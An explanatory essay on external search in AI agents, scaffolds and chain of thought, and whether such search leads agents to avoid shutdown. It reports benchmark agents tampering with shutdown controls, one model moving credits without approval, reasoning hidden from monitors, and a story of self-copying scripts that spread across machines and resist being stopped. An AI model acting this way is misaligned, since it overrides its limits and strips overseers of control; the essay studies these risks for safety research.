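# Search in Scaffolding and Inference-Time Compute, and Whether It Would Discover Shutdown Avoidance

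## What external search is, and what it would mean for it to discover shutdown avoidance

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Many AI systems that run on language models solve problems by search: they generate several candidate answers, plans or steps and choose among them by some measure of quality. Much of that search happens outside the model, either in ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly or in reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Where it happens matters to AI safety researchers because they have long worried that a capable problem-solving system will discover that it does its task better when nobody can switch it off. Search that leaves a written record may make that discovery more likely or easier to catch, and quite possibly both.

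*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests for shutdown avoidance in a small simulated workplace. An agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) must finish and submit a set of data analyses on a virtual machine that will soon go out of service. The workspace holds the datasets, the analysis instructions, a written policy on the machine's lifecycle, and the configuration, scheduled job and script that will take the machine down. The authorised way to finish is to analyse the data, request an extension if time runs short, and submit through the official tool. The agent can also interfere with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running. The prompt never mentions this shortcut, so the agent can discover it only by looking round the workspace.

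At the deadline, the machine switches off and any unfinished work on it is lost. The ten models tested ran on outside providers' servers, so the switch-off would not have affected them. An agent that stopped the switch-off would still be showing shutdown avoidance, which means behaviour that prevents, delays or works around a system's being stopped, whatever causes that behaviour. The term covers an agent that edits the shutdown script because it misread its instructions, as well as one that explains in its reasoning text why it needs another hour and then edits the script.

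### Search inside the network and outside it

Training a language model sets its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software adds that token to the input and runs the network again, so a page of text takes hundreds of forward passes.

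In internal search, a network would compare alternatives within its own computation, before it outputs any token. This leaves no readable record, and how much of it today's networks do is an unsettled empirical question. External search runs across many forward passes, through a program around the model or the text the model writes.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, put the general case in one line:

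$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{F}(f_\theta, x; c)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $c$ is a budget measured in samples, reasoning steps, levels of depth, rounds of checking or tool calls. The weights stay frozen, so any improvement comes from raising $c$ and from how the procedure $\mathcal{F}$ uses it. The budget limits inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

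Some methods use more inference-time compute without adding external search. Niu and colleagues also describe looped transformers, which apply one block of the network repeatedly, and recurrent-depth models, which iterate on hidden numerical states. Both do their extra computation inside the network, where a reader can't follow it.

Search is "external" when the comparison happens outside the network, where several candidates exist as text or program data and something picks one. Forward passes still produce every candidate, as well as every score when a language model does the scoring. The weights therefore still largely determine what the candidates are.

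### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest external search draws $n$ complete answers from the model and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. A scorer is a model, test or rule that rates candidates.

```
candidates = []
repeat n times:
    candidates.append(model.answer(task))
return the candidate with the highest scorer(task, candidate)
```

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the system's output as $y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} V(x, y_i)$, where $V$ is the scorer and the $y_i$ are the $n$ answers. Cobbe and colleagues established the method for mathematics problems in 2021, with a trained verifier as $V$. A vote can also select the answer. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents and found one, Agentless, that by default generates 20 candidate fixes for a bug, each in isolation, and then takes the majority choice.

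Niu and colleagues point out that drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct but doesn't ensure that the scorer finds it, and that no scorer can recover an answer the model never proposed. Suppose a program draws twenty plans for the analysis job on the machine with the deadline, and the scorer estimates how many analyses each plan would complete. A plan that begins by postponing the switch-off may well get the highest estimate, since this scorer counts only analyses. But the scorer can't select such a plan unless it is among the twenty.

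### Tree search over reasoning steps

Tree search proposes several next steps, scores the partial plans and extends the promising ones, whereas best-of-n scores only finished answers. A simple version of tree search keeps the best $b$ plans at each level and has the model generate $k$ continuations of each.

```
kept = [empty plan]
repeat until the depth limit:
    extended = []
    for each plan in kept:
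        for each of k next steps from model.propose(task, plan):
            extended.append(plan + step)
    kept = the b plans in extended that the scorer rates highest
return the plan in kept that the scorer rates highest
```

With three continuations per plan and four levels, there are 81 possible complete plans. A search that keeps two plans per level scores only 21 plans, most of them partial. People use this kind of search because it scores so few plans, but it also makes the scorer more powerful than in best-of-n, because a low score early on removes every plan that would have grown from that branch. The search can also commit to a direction before it is clear where that direction leads. For example, "Read the machine's lifecycle configuration" is a sensible first step whether the plan is to find out the agent's deadline or to change it.

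The best-known version of this idea for language models is Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. Two of the coding agents that Rombaut studied search trees of actions. DARS-Agent generates alternative actions at certain branch points and uses a language model as a critic to choose among them. It never revises an earlier choice based on later results. Moatless Tools runs Monte Carlo tree search, the family of algorithms used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It gives each node a reward between −100 and +100, passes rewards back up the tree to the steps that led there, and uses visit counts to balance exploring promising branches against trying new ones.

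The same agent in Moatless Tools can also be configured to run in a plain loop, without a search tree. So two runs of the same software with the same weights can differ in whether they search.

### The scaffold loop

A scaffold is the ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. Engineers increasingly call it a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms but, where it needs a distinction, reserves "harness" for the finished product with its interface and permission system. Most deployed agents work in a plain loop. Seven of the thirteen agents in Rombaut's study use a cycle of thought, action and observation as their main control structure. The pattern goes back to ReAct, a 2023 method that interleaves written reasoning with actions and their results.

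*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command to list files, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

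An agent loop can behave like a search carried out over time. At any moment there may be only one proposed action, with no alternative to compare it with and no separate scorer, but over a whole run the agent tries a route, sees what happens and tries another. The traces from *Instrumental Choices* fit this description. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the runs across the benchmark's seven tasks in which an agent took a shortcut, and an audit by language models supported that classification in 83 of them. In 74 of the 83, the agent had attempted the official route first. Most of these shortcuts had nothing to do with shutdown, but they show agents turning to a shortcut after an earlier attempt stalled.

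Limits on the loop vary widely. In the benchmark, each run could last at most 160 messages and 1,800 seconds of working time. Among the production systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Gemini CLI stops by default after 100 turns in a session, and Mistral Vibe has separate caps on turns, price and tokens. OpenCode sets no default limit on steps. Pi has no turn cap or automatic cost cut-off, and its developers document both omissions as deliberate.

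Permissions restrict which actions a plan may contain, but not its length. They may not cover every tool. For example, the Codex sandbox that Bolin describes confines the shell tool that Codex supplies, but tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

### Extended chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Early work prompted models to write out intermediate steps, which improved their arithmetic and symbolic reasoning without changing their weights. Current reasoning models write much longer chains. They may propose an approach, find a mistake in it, and go back and try something else, all in one continuous text.

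A long chain of thought of this kind is external search by the definition above, because the alternatives appear as text across many forward passes. But the search procedure is in the model's weights, not in code that a programmer wrote. In best-of-n, an engineer can replace the line of code that sets $n$ or the line that calls the scorer. In a chain of thought, the model both proposes and judges the options, and it learned to do both in training. Niu and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) stabilised the growth of long reasoning and drew out error-correcting behaviour that the base model already had.

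The available controls are correspondingly coarse. Budget forcing, a method in the same survey, cuts the reasoning off at a set length or prolongs it by inserting the word "Wait". This controls how long the model reasons but doesn't directly control which options it considers. On the machine due to be shut down, a token limit could stop an agent's reasoning just before or just after it got to the shutdown script.

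Text may also be readable to some parties and not others. Bolin reports that when Codex calls an OpenAI model, the reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The company that runs the model and the company that runs the agent may therefore have quite different records of the same run.

| Form | Who proposes candidates | Who scores them | What the record can hold | What caps the search |
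|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | The model, in $n$ separate attempts | A trained verifier, a test, or a vote among the answers | All $n$ answers and their scores, if the program saves the losers | Number of samples, tokens per answer |
| Tree search | The model, a few next steps at a time | A model acting as critic, or a numerical reward | Every branch and score, including abandoned branches if the program saves them | Steps per branch, plans kept, depth, total model calls |
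| Scaffold loop | The model, usually one action at a time | Mostly the model itself, in the light of tool results | Messages, tool calls and results, and reasoning where the provider releases it | Turns, tokens, time, money, tool permissions |
| Extended chain of thought | The model, within one text | The model, within the same text | The reasoning text, or only a summary of it | Tokens, with little control over which options come up |

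Real systems mix these forms. Eleven of Rombaut's thirteen agents combine more than one control structure, and a reasoning model inside a scaffold loop writes a chain of thought before each action.

The trace is the stored record of a run, including its reasoning text, candidates, tool calls and results. Some engineers now store it separately from the rest of the system. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with three separate parts: the loop that calls the model, the sandbox where commands run, and an append-only log of events. The stated reason is crash recovery, since a new loop can read the log and resume from the last event. As a side effect, the log remains after the machine the agent was working on is gone, so an investigator could still read what the agent had planned for that machine.

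### Discovery, selection and execution

The agent with the unfinished analyses has to get through three stages to keep its machine running on purpose. The first is discovery, when a shutdown-avoiding plan appears among the candidates. For example, one of twenty sampled plans might move the switch-off date, or the model might write in its reasoning that the agent has permission to edit the decommissioning script. This counts as discovery whether the model recalled the idea from its training text or worked it out on the spot. The second stage is selection, when the scorer, the vote or the model's own judgement picks that plan over the others. The third is execution, when the agent carries out the plan.

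An agent can stop at any of these stages. In another of the benchmark's tasks, an agent has to make up a shortfall of cloud credits after the official remedies prove insufficient. GPT-5.5 reported that transferring credits from another team needed finance department approval and was outside the official workflow, and it left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 also found this option, but selected it and moved 500 credits.

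In the task with the deadline, an automatic detector flagged two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as misconduct. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues read the traces and found that the model had kept to the official tools and declined to tamper with the shutdown. The detector had apparently misclassified commands that read files as attempts to write them. A count of "shutdown avoidance" can therefore include runs that went no further than discovery, so comparing rates between studies requires knowing which stage each study measured.

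An agent can also select a plan and fail to execute it. Mistral Vibe, for example, has a read-only mode that blocks the tools that write to files. In such a mode, an agent might decide to edit the shutdown script but be unable to, leaving the plan stated plainly in its trace.

The time between the stages depends on the form of search. Best-of-n over written plans leaves a pause after selection, when a person or a program can inspect the winning plan before it is executed. A scaffold loop has almost no pause unless someone builds in a request for permission, because the model outputs a tool call and the scaffold runs it next.

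In tree search over real actions, the system may have to carry out a step before it can score it. DARS-Agent resets its container at each branch point and replays the earlier actions, while Moatless Tools holds file changes in memory during the search. A branch that tampers with a shutdown script then changes only a disposable copy. On a live machine without a reset, exploring that branch would change the real script.

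### Why people expect search to find it

Nobody asks these agents to stay switched on, so the claim that search will discover shutdown avoidance needs an argument. The usual one is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, help with most final goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues credit it to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, among others. A system that no longer runs cannot work towards anything, so continuing to run is useful for nearly any goal. The thesis also includes a prediction that agents that reason well about means and ends will, by default, tend to pursue such subgoals, which one can doubt while accepting that the subgoals are useful.

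General search seems likely to lead a system from an ordinary task to shutdown avoidance. A scorer that measures only task success will rate a plan higher when the plan removes an obstacle to success, and being switched off partway through would stop the system from finishing the task. By this argument, the model doesn't need to have been trained to want to survive. A wide enough search with such a scorer should be enough, for data analysis or any other task that a shutdown would interrupt.

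The argument depends on four conditions. The model must have some probability of proposing a shutdown-avoiding plan in a single sample. This probability is the base rate, and if it is zero, no number of samples will help. The shutdown must come before the task is done. The scorer must not mark the plan down for breaking a rule. There must also be no ordinary plan that scores just as well, and often there is one. Where the benchmark left the official route open, agents finished through it in 1,407 of 1,470 valid runs across all seven tasks. The benchmark ensured that the official route could work, so the figure does not show how often real work offers such a route. It does show that a useful shortcut can be available and still offer no advantage over the official route.

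None of these conditions specifies where the search runs. The first question is therefore whether a system is more or less likely to discover shutdown avoidance when the candidates pass through a program or a written text instead of staying inside the network. The second question is about monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect the behaviour of interest. If a system does discover that avoiding shutdown helps its task, is that discovery easier to detect when the search is external?

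## The view that external search is safer because people can read and limit it

Some researchers would rather have an AI system search in written text than inside its network, even if writing also makes the system better at finding plans. They reason that people can read text and can edit or stop an ordinary program. The main statements of this view date from 2022 and 2023, when language models had only recently begun to reason in writing and programmers were building the first agents around them.

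### Overseeing what a model writes

Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" in August 2022. Researchers were already prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step because it improved their answers. Lanham suggested requiring this for safety too, so that the reasoning could be checked before anyone acted on the answer.

She targeted reasoning that people would not approve of, especially reasoning that involves convergent subgoals such as self-preservation and gaining power. In the simulated workplace with the deadline, an agent might write that it can't finish before the machine goes down and should therefore change the switch-off date. An overseer who reads that sentence before the agent edits anything can step in.

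For the proposal to work, researchers must be able to test whether a model's written reasoning is authentic and to build models that pass the tests. People or automated tools must then oversee the reasoning.

CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, requires authentic reasoning to lead to the conclusion instead of justifying it afterwards, include every critical step, and contain no hidden messages. As well as reading the reasoning, testers can cut it short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this sort and reported in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) that whether a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task and the model's size.

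Lanham suggested building authentic reasoners by giving models fewer layers, so that they can do less in one forward pass and depend more on what they write. She also suggested training a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state partway through the reasoning, while training the model to make those guesses fail. The model should then work out its answer as it writes, rather than beforehand. She offered both ideas as illustrations and had not tried either. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a later proposal, has the same aim and notes that comparatively few researchers work on preventing unreadable reasoning from becoming the norm.

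Lanham imagined overseeing the model with simpler automated tools that would scan its reasoning before it acted. If a tool found something objectionable, it would block the action and raise an alarm. She also considered training the model on human approval of its reasoning, but warned that this could push it to obscure that reasoning.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the worst harm might involve no objectionable reasoning. People usually exterminate a species unintentionally, by clearing a forest or spraying a pesticide when nobody is trying to keep the species alive. An AI system carrying out a very large project could harm people in the same way, and its reasoning would contain nothing for an overseer to flag, because the system never considered the people it harmed. The overseer would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan unaided. CeSIA accepts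 this as a limit of the method.

Lanham replied that she was addressing one especially harmful failure and that many others would remain even if the research succeeded. Another commenter suggested that various models, some of them smaller, could check the text for harmful side effects. Wentworth doubted that anyone would think of all the right questions to ask them. He said that asking the AI which questions to ask would work only if it were already thoroughly aligned.

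His objection also applies to shutdown, but less strongly. An agent might delete a scheduled job to free up memory without considering that the job was going to switch off the machine, so its reasoning would be only about memory. But the overseer knows in advance which files control the shutdown and can watch for changes to them, even when the agent's reasoning isn't about shutdown. Wentworth's case is harder because nobody can list everything that a very large project might damage.

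### Why a long plan would not fit in one forward pass

Requiring a system to state its reasoning completely can hurt its performance, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. Critics of Lanham's proposal pointed out that systems trained end to end have tended to beat systems with human-readable parts. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) claimed that agents would be very easy to interpret because they "think in English", and a reader replied that it might be more efficient to let them think in their own language. One hopeful answer was that mathematics and programming already demand explicit steps, and that success in such fields might be enough to transform the economy.

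Fabien Roger, in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), agreed that forcing a model to write out every important step would severely limit its power, but argued that safety doesn't require this. A model could skip steps, or give a made-up explanation of a simple answer, as long as it couldn't work out a truly dangerous plan without writing some of it down. His argument depends on three hypotheses about the first AGIs, by which he means the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks.

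Roger first supposed that a language model would propose and evaluate these systems' plans, though they might also use image models or explicit search procedures like the one in AlphaGo. He supposed this because he thought a search procedure could not propose or evaluate real-world plans by itself. He thought the hypothesis could still fail if reinforcement learning produced agents that plan well without generating any text.

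The next hypothesis is that no single forward pass can find an effective plan to defeat humanity. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer has to wait for the one below it. A forward pass through $L$ layers can do a great deal in parallel but only about $L$ steps in sequence. Writing $T$ tokens raises the limit, because each new token can build on the ones before it:

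$$\text{steps in sequence} \le L \times T$$

Chinchilla, a large language model from 2022, has 80 layers. If such a model writes 4,000 tokens, the limit on its serial computation rises from 80 steps to 320,000. Roger thinks this overstates the gain because most tokens carry no useful intermediate result. If one token in ten carries one, the model gets about 32,000 steps.

Roger expected models before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers, because deeper ones would cost too much to train. He got this figure by extrapolating the relation between model size and depth, which he calls highly speculative. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to think up a complex deceptive plan, so the plan takes more than 100,000 sequential steps. Roger concludes that 2,000 steps, one per layer, don't feel like enough.

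Training could overcome this limit by storing a ready-made plan in the weights. Roger doubts that it would, because training doesn't reward the first 1% of a takeover and so wouldn't build up the habit. He admits that the comparison with neurons is loose, since a trained network may need far fewer steps than a brain, and that a system extremely good at hacking might succeed by following simple rules of thumb.

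The remaining hypothesis is that language models will solve complex tasks by writing in English, or in some other language with plenty of human text. The text may carry some information that people can't see, but it won't be mostly opaque. Pretraining (learning to predict human text) has already taught the model to reason in this language. To use a private code, the model would need new mechanisms for reading, writing and reasoning, which Roger thought would be hard to build through reinforcement learning. He also thought having to choose one word at a time helps a model by removing noise and committing it to one line of thought.

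Roger gave a probability of around 20% that the hypotheses would all hold, conditional on AGI before 2030. He called them "likely", although 20% is well below even odds. He argued that this chance was high enough to justify research into making such systems safe, since they would not be safe by default.

Tomek Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* makes a similar argument from architecture, that a complicated enough computation has to pass through the text. Korbak also observes that agents tend to write out their plans and often fail to keep information out of their reasoning when told to.

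The argument from depth is strongest for long and difficult plans, but a plan to avoid shutdown can be very short. The agent in the simulated workplace has to find one configuration file and change one date, and the idea of postponing a deadline is common in the text models train on. Roger's estimate doesn't imply that this idea needs more than one forward pass. The agent still needs tool calls to carry it out, and the scaffold can record them. An overseer might see the agent open the file and change the date without reading why, so for a plan this short, the log of actions may be more useful than the reasoning.

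Even when plans are long, someone has to catch them. Roger describes a system in which language models assign subtasks to one another in plain English. An oversight system summarises their exchanges, pauses the work when something new comes up, and sends critical steps to several independent teams of people. If it finds a problem, it can discard that piece of text and generate another.

He also works out how reliable the detection must be. Suppose the system produces one deceptive plan an hour for ten years, or 87,600 plans. Roger puts the chance that at least one gets through at 0.08, which implies that the overseers miss about one plan in a million. If they retrain the model after each plan they catch, and each retraining makes the wait for the next plan 1% longer, the system produces fewer than 700 deceptive plans in ten years, and Roger puts the chance at 0.0006. Both results assume a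 very low miss rate, and the second assumes that it stays constant during retraining. If retraining also teaches the model to hide its reasoning, as Lanham feared, the miss rate will go up.

### Goals, beliefs and plans in plain text

Lanham and Roger focus mainly on what a model writes while it works. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), look at what the scaffold around the model stores. Their "language agent" combines a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its goals, beliefs, plans and observations. The scaffold determines how the model uses each file.

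Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a running record of what it has observed. The language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions, and writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him. AutoGPT, a popular program from the same year, applied a similar design to real tasks. *On AutoGPT* describes how GPT-4 generated tasks, queued and ranked them, and carried them out, keeping track of its work in a memory outside the model.

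Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, argue that this design eases three problems that make AI systems hard to align.

Reward misspecification occurs when the formula used to train a system doesn't express what its designer wants. Researchers once tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. With a language agent, the designer can write "put the red brick on the blue brick", and the model uses common sense to interpret the instruction.

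Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns another goal that also earns reward during training, and the difference appears only in new conditions. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a language agent would understand that keys are for opening chests and would stop once it had enough.

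They worry that a trained agent could come to want power for its own sake because power was useful during training. Staying in operation is useful too, so their argument covers an agent that learns to value its own survival, but not one that understands that staying on is only a means. An agent with that understanding would leave the shutdown script alone after finishing its work, but might still edit the script if the shutdown threatened to interrupt the work. Its understanding could even help it work out that editing the script would let it finish.

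For those cases, the authors rely on written constraints, such as "do not harm humans", and on their answer to the third problem, uninterpretability, which is that nobody can fully explain why a neural network produces a given output. They answer that people can predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires without being able to explain their neurons, and that a language agent keeps its equivalents of beliefs and desires in files that anyone with access can read.

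To show what this could be worth, the authors start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that people permanently lose control of AGI. Carlsmith's argument has six steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take AGI as given, so they use only the last four and multiply his probabilities for those:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.1$$

The terms are the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents lower the first and third "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If that means dividing the first and third by ten and the second by two, the product falls to about 0.0005. If it means cutting the first and third by half and the second by a quarter, the product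 is about 0.019. The results differ by a factor of nearly forty depending on how one interprets the two adverbs, so the calculation illustrates their argument but adds no evidence for it.

Critics objected that an agent's stored text may not function the way it reads. For example, a programmer could write code that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when the agent retrieves it. The file would read "do not write a poem", and the agent would write one. Proponents replied that this code is part of the architecture, so anyone who reads the architecture can work out what the stored text means. This reply is good for the code but weaker for the model, which has to interpret the sentences using weights that nobody can read in the same way.

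They also consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. They find this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so a long scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. Critics replied that a capable model could easily guess from its prompt that it was inside an agent, and could work out the same scheme again on each call instead of storing it.

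### Where people can intervene in a shutdown case

Applied to the machine with the deadline, the view recommends a scaffold along these lines:

```
repeat until the task is done, the budget is spent or someone presses stop:
    plans = n plans from model.propose(goal, memory)
    allowed = the plans that pass reviewer(plan)
    if allowed is empty: pause and ask a person
    best = the plan in allowed with the highest scorer(goal, plan)
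    carry out the next step of best
```

The goal is a sentence in a file, so an operator can change "submit all the analyses" to "submit what you have finished by the deadline", and the shutdown then no longer interferes with the task. An engineer can also edit the scorer to subtract points for any change to the machine's lifecycle settings. Neither edit requires retraining the model.

The reviewer offers a firmer control than the scorer, because a high score can't outweigh a rejection. The reviewer might be a simple rule that refuses any plan that writes to the shutdown script, or it might be another language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and automatically stopping the agent if a plan fails the review. They also suggest letting an agent act only when, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. That would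 block a plan that only one copy in ten proposes, whereas best-of-n sampling with a poorly designed scorer would select it.

The loop also contains the stop condition. When ordinary software ends the loop, the model receives no further calls, so stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation. But the agent must not be able to edit the loop, the reviewer or the stop control. The simulated workplace deliberately breaks that rule by giving the agent access to the shutdown script.

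These controls apply to search that a program carries out, but not to the choices a model makes within its own chain of thought. A reviewer can still reject the final action in either case. The case for external search is therefore strongest where an engineer wrote the search procedure, and it weakens as the model's weights encode more of that procedure.

### How the forecasts fit the agents of 2026

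Roger was right about the basic design. The coding agents of 2026 are built around language models and do long tasks by writing text, calling tools and reading the results. Their weights generally stay fixed during a run, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed. A commenter on Roger's post predicted that at least 90% of the AIs doing professional work would consist of small, tightly specified components that keep no state of their own, because nothing else would be reliable enough. Roger thought there was a 5% chance that the first AGIs would fit a strict version of that design. He expected a looser arrangement, and an agent like Codex, which decides what to do as it goes, is much closer to that.

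Training has changed more than the 2023 authors allowed for. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks as the major new training stage of 2025. Models trained this way still reason in text, which fits Roger's account, but Roger also named stronger reinforcement learning as the most likely reason the text would become unreadable.

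It also weakens the argument about rewards. Users still give an agent its goal in English, but the model now learns how to pursue goals partly from a reward that somebody had to specify. If training rewards any change that makes a coding test pass, a model can learn to cheat the test, and a clearly worded request may not undo the habit. Language agents therefore no longer avoid reward misspecification, if they ever did, because part of the problem has moved from the agent's goal to the training of its underlying model.

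The reassurance about GPT-10 has held up least well. In 2026 the prompt usually includes a statement that the model is working as an agent and a description of the tools it can use, so the model doesn't have to infer either from other clues.

Plans are also harder to find now than they were in the Smallville design. Many agents choose one action at a time and keep their plan in the chain of thought, not in a separate file that a reviewer could grade. A company that runs Codex sees only a summary of that reasoning, so its reviewer may have little evidence of the plan except the next tool call. The company running an agent still controls the tools, the budget and the stop button, so it can limit the search more easily than it can read it.

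In a later essay on controlling the motivations of AI systems, Carlsmith treats the approach more modestly, as one of three routes to transparency. He calls it "open agency", which means building more transparent agents out of parts that remain black boxes. The other routes are making the networks themselves interpretable and replacing them with a more transparent kind of AI.

Roger's limit on depth still holds for an ordinary transformer, but a looped transformer reuses its layers. Running 50 layers four times gives 200 sequential steps, so his figure of 2,000 should be compared with the number of layers multiplied by the number of loops. His 20% estimate can't be scored yet because we don't know whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

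## The view that any strong enough search finds shutdown avoidance, wherever it runs

People who favour external search hope to catch a bad plan before anyone carries it out. Other researchers think the problem arises earlier, when plans are scored, because some bad plans score well and moving the search from the network into a program doesn't change their scores.

Suppose the agent in the simulated workplace has twelve analyses to submit but time for only eight before it is switched off, with no chance of an extension. If the scorer counts submitted analyses, a plan that keeps to the deadline earns at most 8 points, while a plan that first postpones the switch-off date can earn 12. A program that compares the two plans as text will select the 12-point plan, and so will a network that compares them in its internal computations, if it scores them the same way.

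### A text predictor and a request for paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online essay from 2022, presents this idea as a story. Someone has built a text predictor like the one behind ChatGPT, but with better intuition than any human who has ever lived. The builder has carefully left out everything that worries safety researchers. The model has no wants and no memory between calls, one forward pass is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought, and its training never rewarded it for gathering resources.

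The builder asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The builder asks for a better way. This time the model answers with a short script, which in outline does the following:

```
ideas = model("list ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    code = model("write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
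    run code
```

The author sees no hidden motive in this answer. The model has learned to give good answers, and it has learned from its training text that language models can write simple programs. A program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. The builder reads the script, decides not to run it, and goes back to the original advice.

The author then imagines that the builder does run it. The script might crash, or it might place a lot of annoying orders and stop. In the version that goes badly, one call to the model suggests coordinating the separate attempts, for example by telling later ones how much time is left. The script can't alter the program that launched it, so another call writes a new version of that program that includes the improvement. The new versions write further versions and spread across the local cluster using access commands found in the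 shell's history. They handle errors so well that one failure doesn't bring down the rest. Eventually one branch starts keeping its results in a database, detects that it is much better coordinated than the others, and shuts them down.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, and no call to it is more capable than the first. The optimization increases outside the model, as prompts produce more prompts. In the title, the tiger is optimality, meaning skill at finding answers that work. Agents are only its teeth, because an agent happens to be an effective tool for getting things done. If the builder forbids calls to the same model, the model's output suggests calling a different one.

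Nobody in the story tries to switch the system off. Anyone who did would find copies on many machines, each able to run without the others. The copies are there so that the system can survive crashes, but they would work just as well against an operator trying to shut it down. That counts as shutdown avoidance, even though no call to the model ever proposed it.

### What the story assumes

The code does nothing until someone runs it. In the story the builder sensibly declines, but today's coding agents routinely run code the model has written, often without asking anyone.

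The model also has to be very capable. Its programs must work often enough that errors don't pile up, and in at least one call it must infer from a fragment of context that the call is part of a larger, badly coordinated system. The author admits that generated code is fragile and that a lot has to go right.

Finally, the script sets no limit on the loop's calls, time or money, and it runs whatever code comes back. A limit of 100 turns, like the default in Gemini CLI, could stop the loop early, but only if it also covered the copies, because a per-session limit would do little against a program that can start new sessions.

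The script runs every idea instead of choosing among them, so it isn't yet a search. Selection begins when one branch shuts down the others, and that branch wins because it is well coordinated. The author describes the whole system as optimizing ruthlessly for paperclips, but no step in the story counts paperclips, so the claim that the original goal drives all this growth is also an assumption.

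One commenter complained that the author had started from an intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and presented them as an argument. The commenter also read the essay as treating agency and optimization power as independent, and called that clearly false on any reasonable definition. The story doesn't depend on that independence, only on a model without goals being able to form part of a system that pursues one, and a scaffold loop with a goal in its prompt can be such a system. The complaint about intuition is harder to answer, because the author describes a possible route from a harmless model to a dangerous system but never estimates how likely any step is.

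### Yudkowsky's claim about plans

The idea behind the story is older. In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it in a series of online conversations, which the institute later published. Ngo thought that AI systems might become very good at understanding the world and solving scientific problems without pursuing goals of their own. Yudkowsky replied that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, whatever the details of the planning process.

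Yudkowsky illustrated this view with a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. It has no mind, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them.

Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select those plans. He said that if it designed a nanomachine, having a person retype the DNA sequence into an email would not obviously be safer than letting the system send it to a laboratory. He accepted that a planner built to solve only hypothetical problems would be somewhat less dangerous. But anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical, so he said it would be "only one line of outer shell command away" from something frightening. A modern scaffold supplies that command by giving the model real problems to solve.

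Yudkowsky thinks the danger of a plan depends on how hard the system has to work to find it. His example of a harmless plan was a program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, which takes no work to find. A plan for something people don't know how to do has to account for many complicated facts, and people may be unable to tell what else it will cause. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the debate gives his position as "It is the plan itself that is risky". If the system planned for a goal that people didn't quite mean, and they carried out the plan without understanding it, the result could be extinction.

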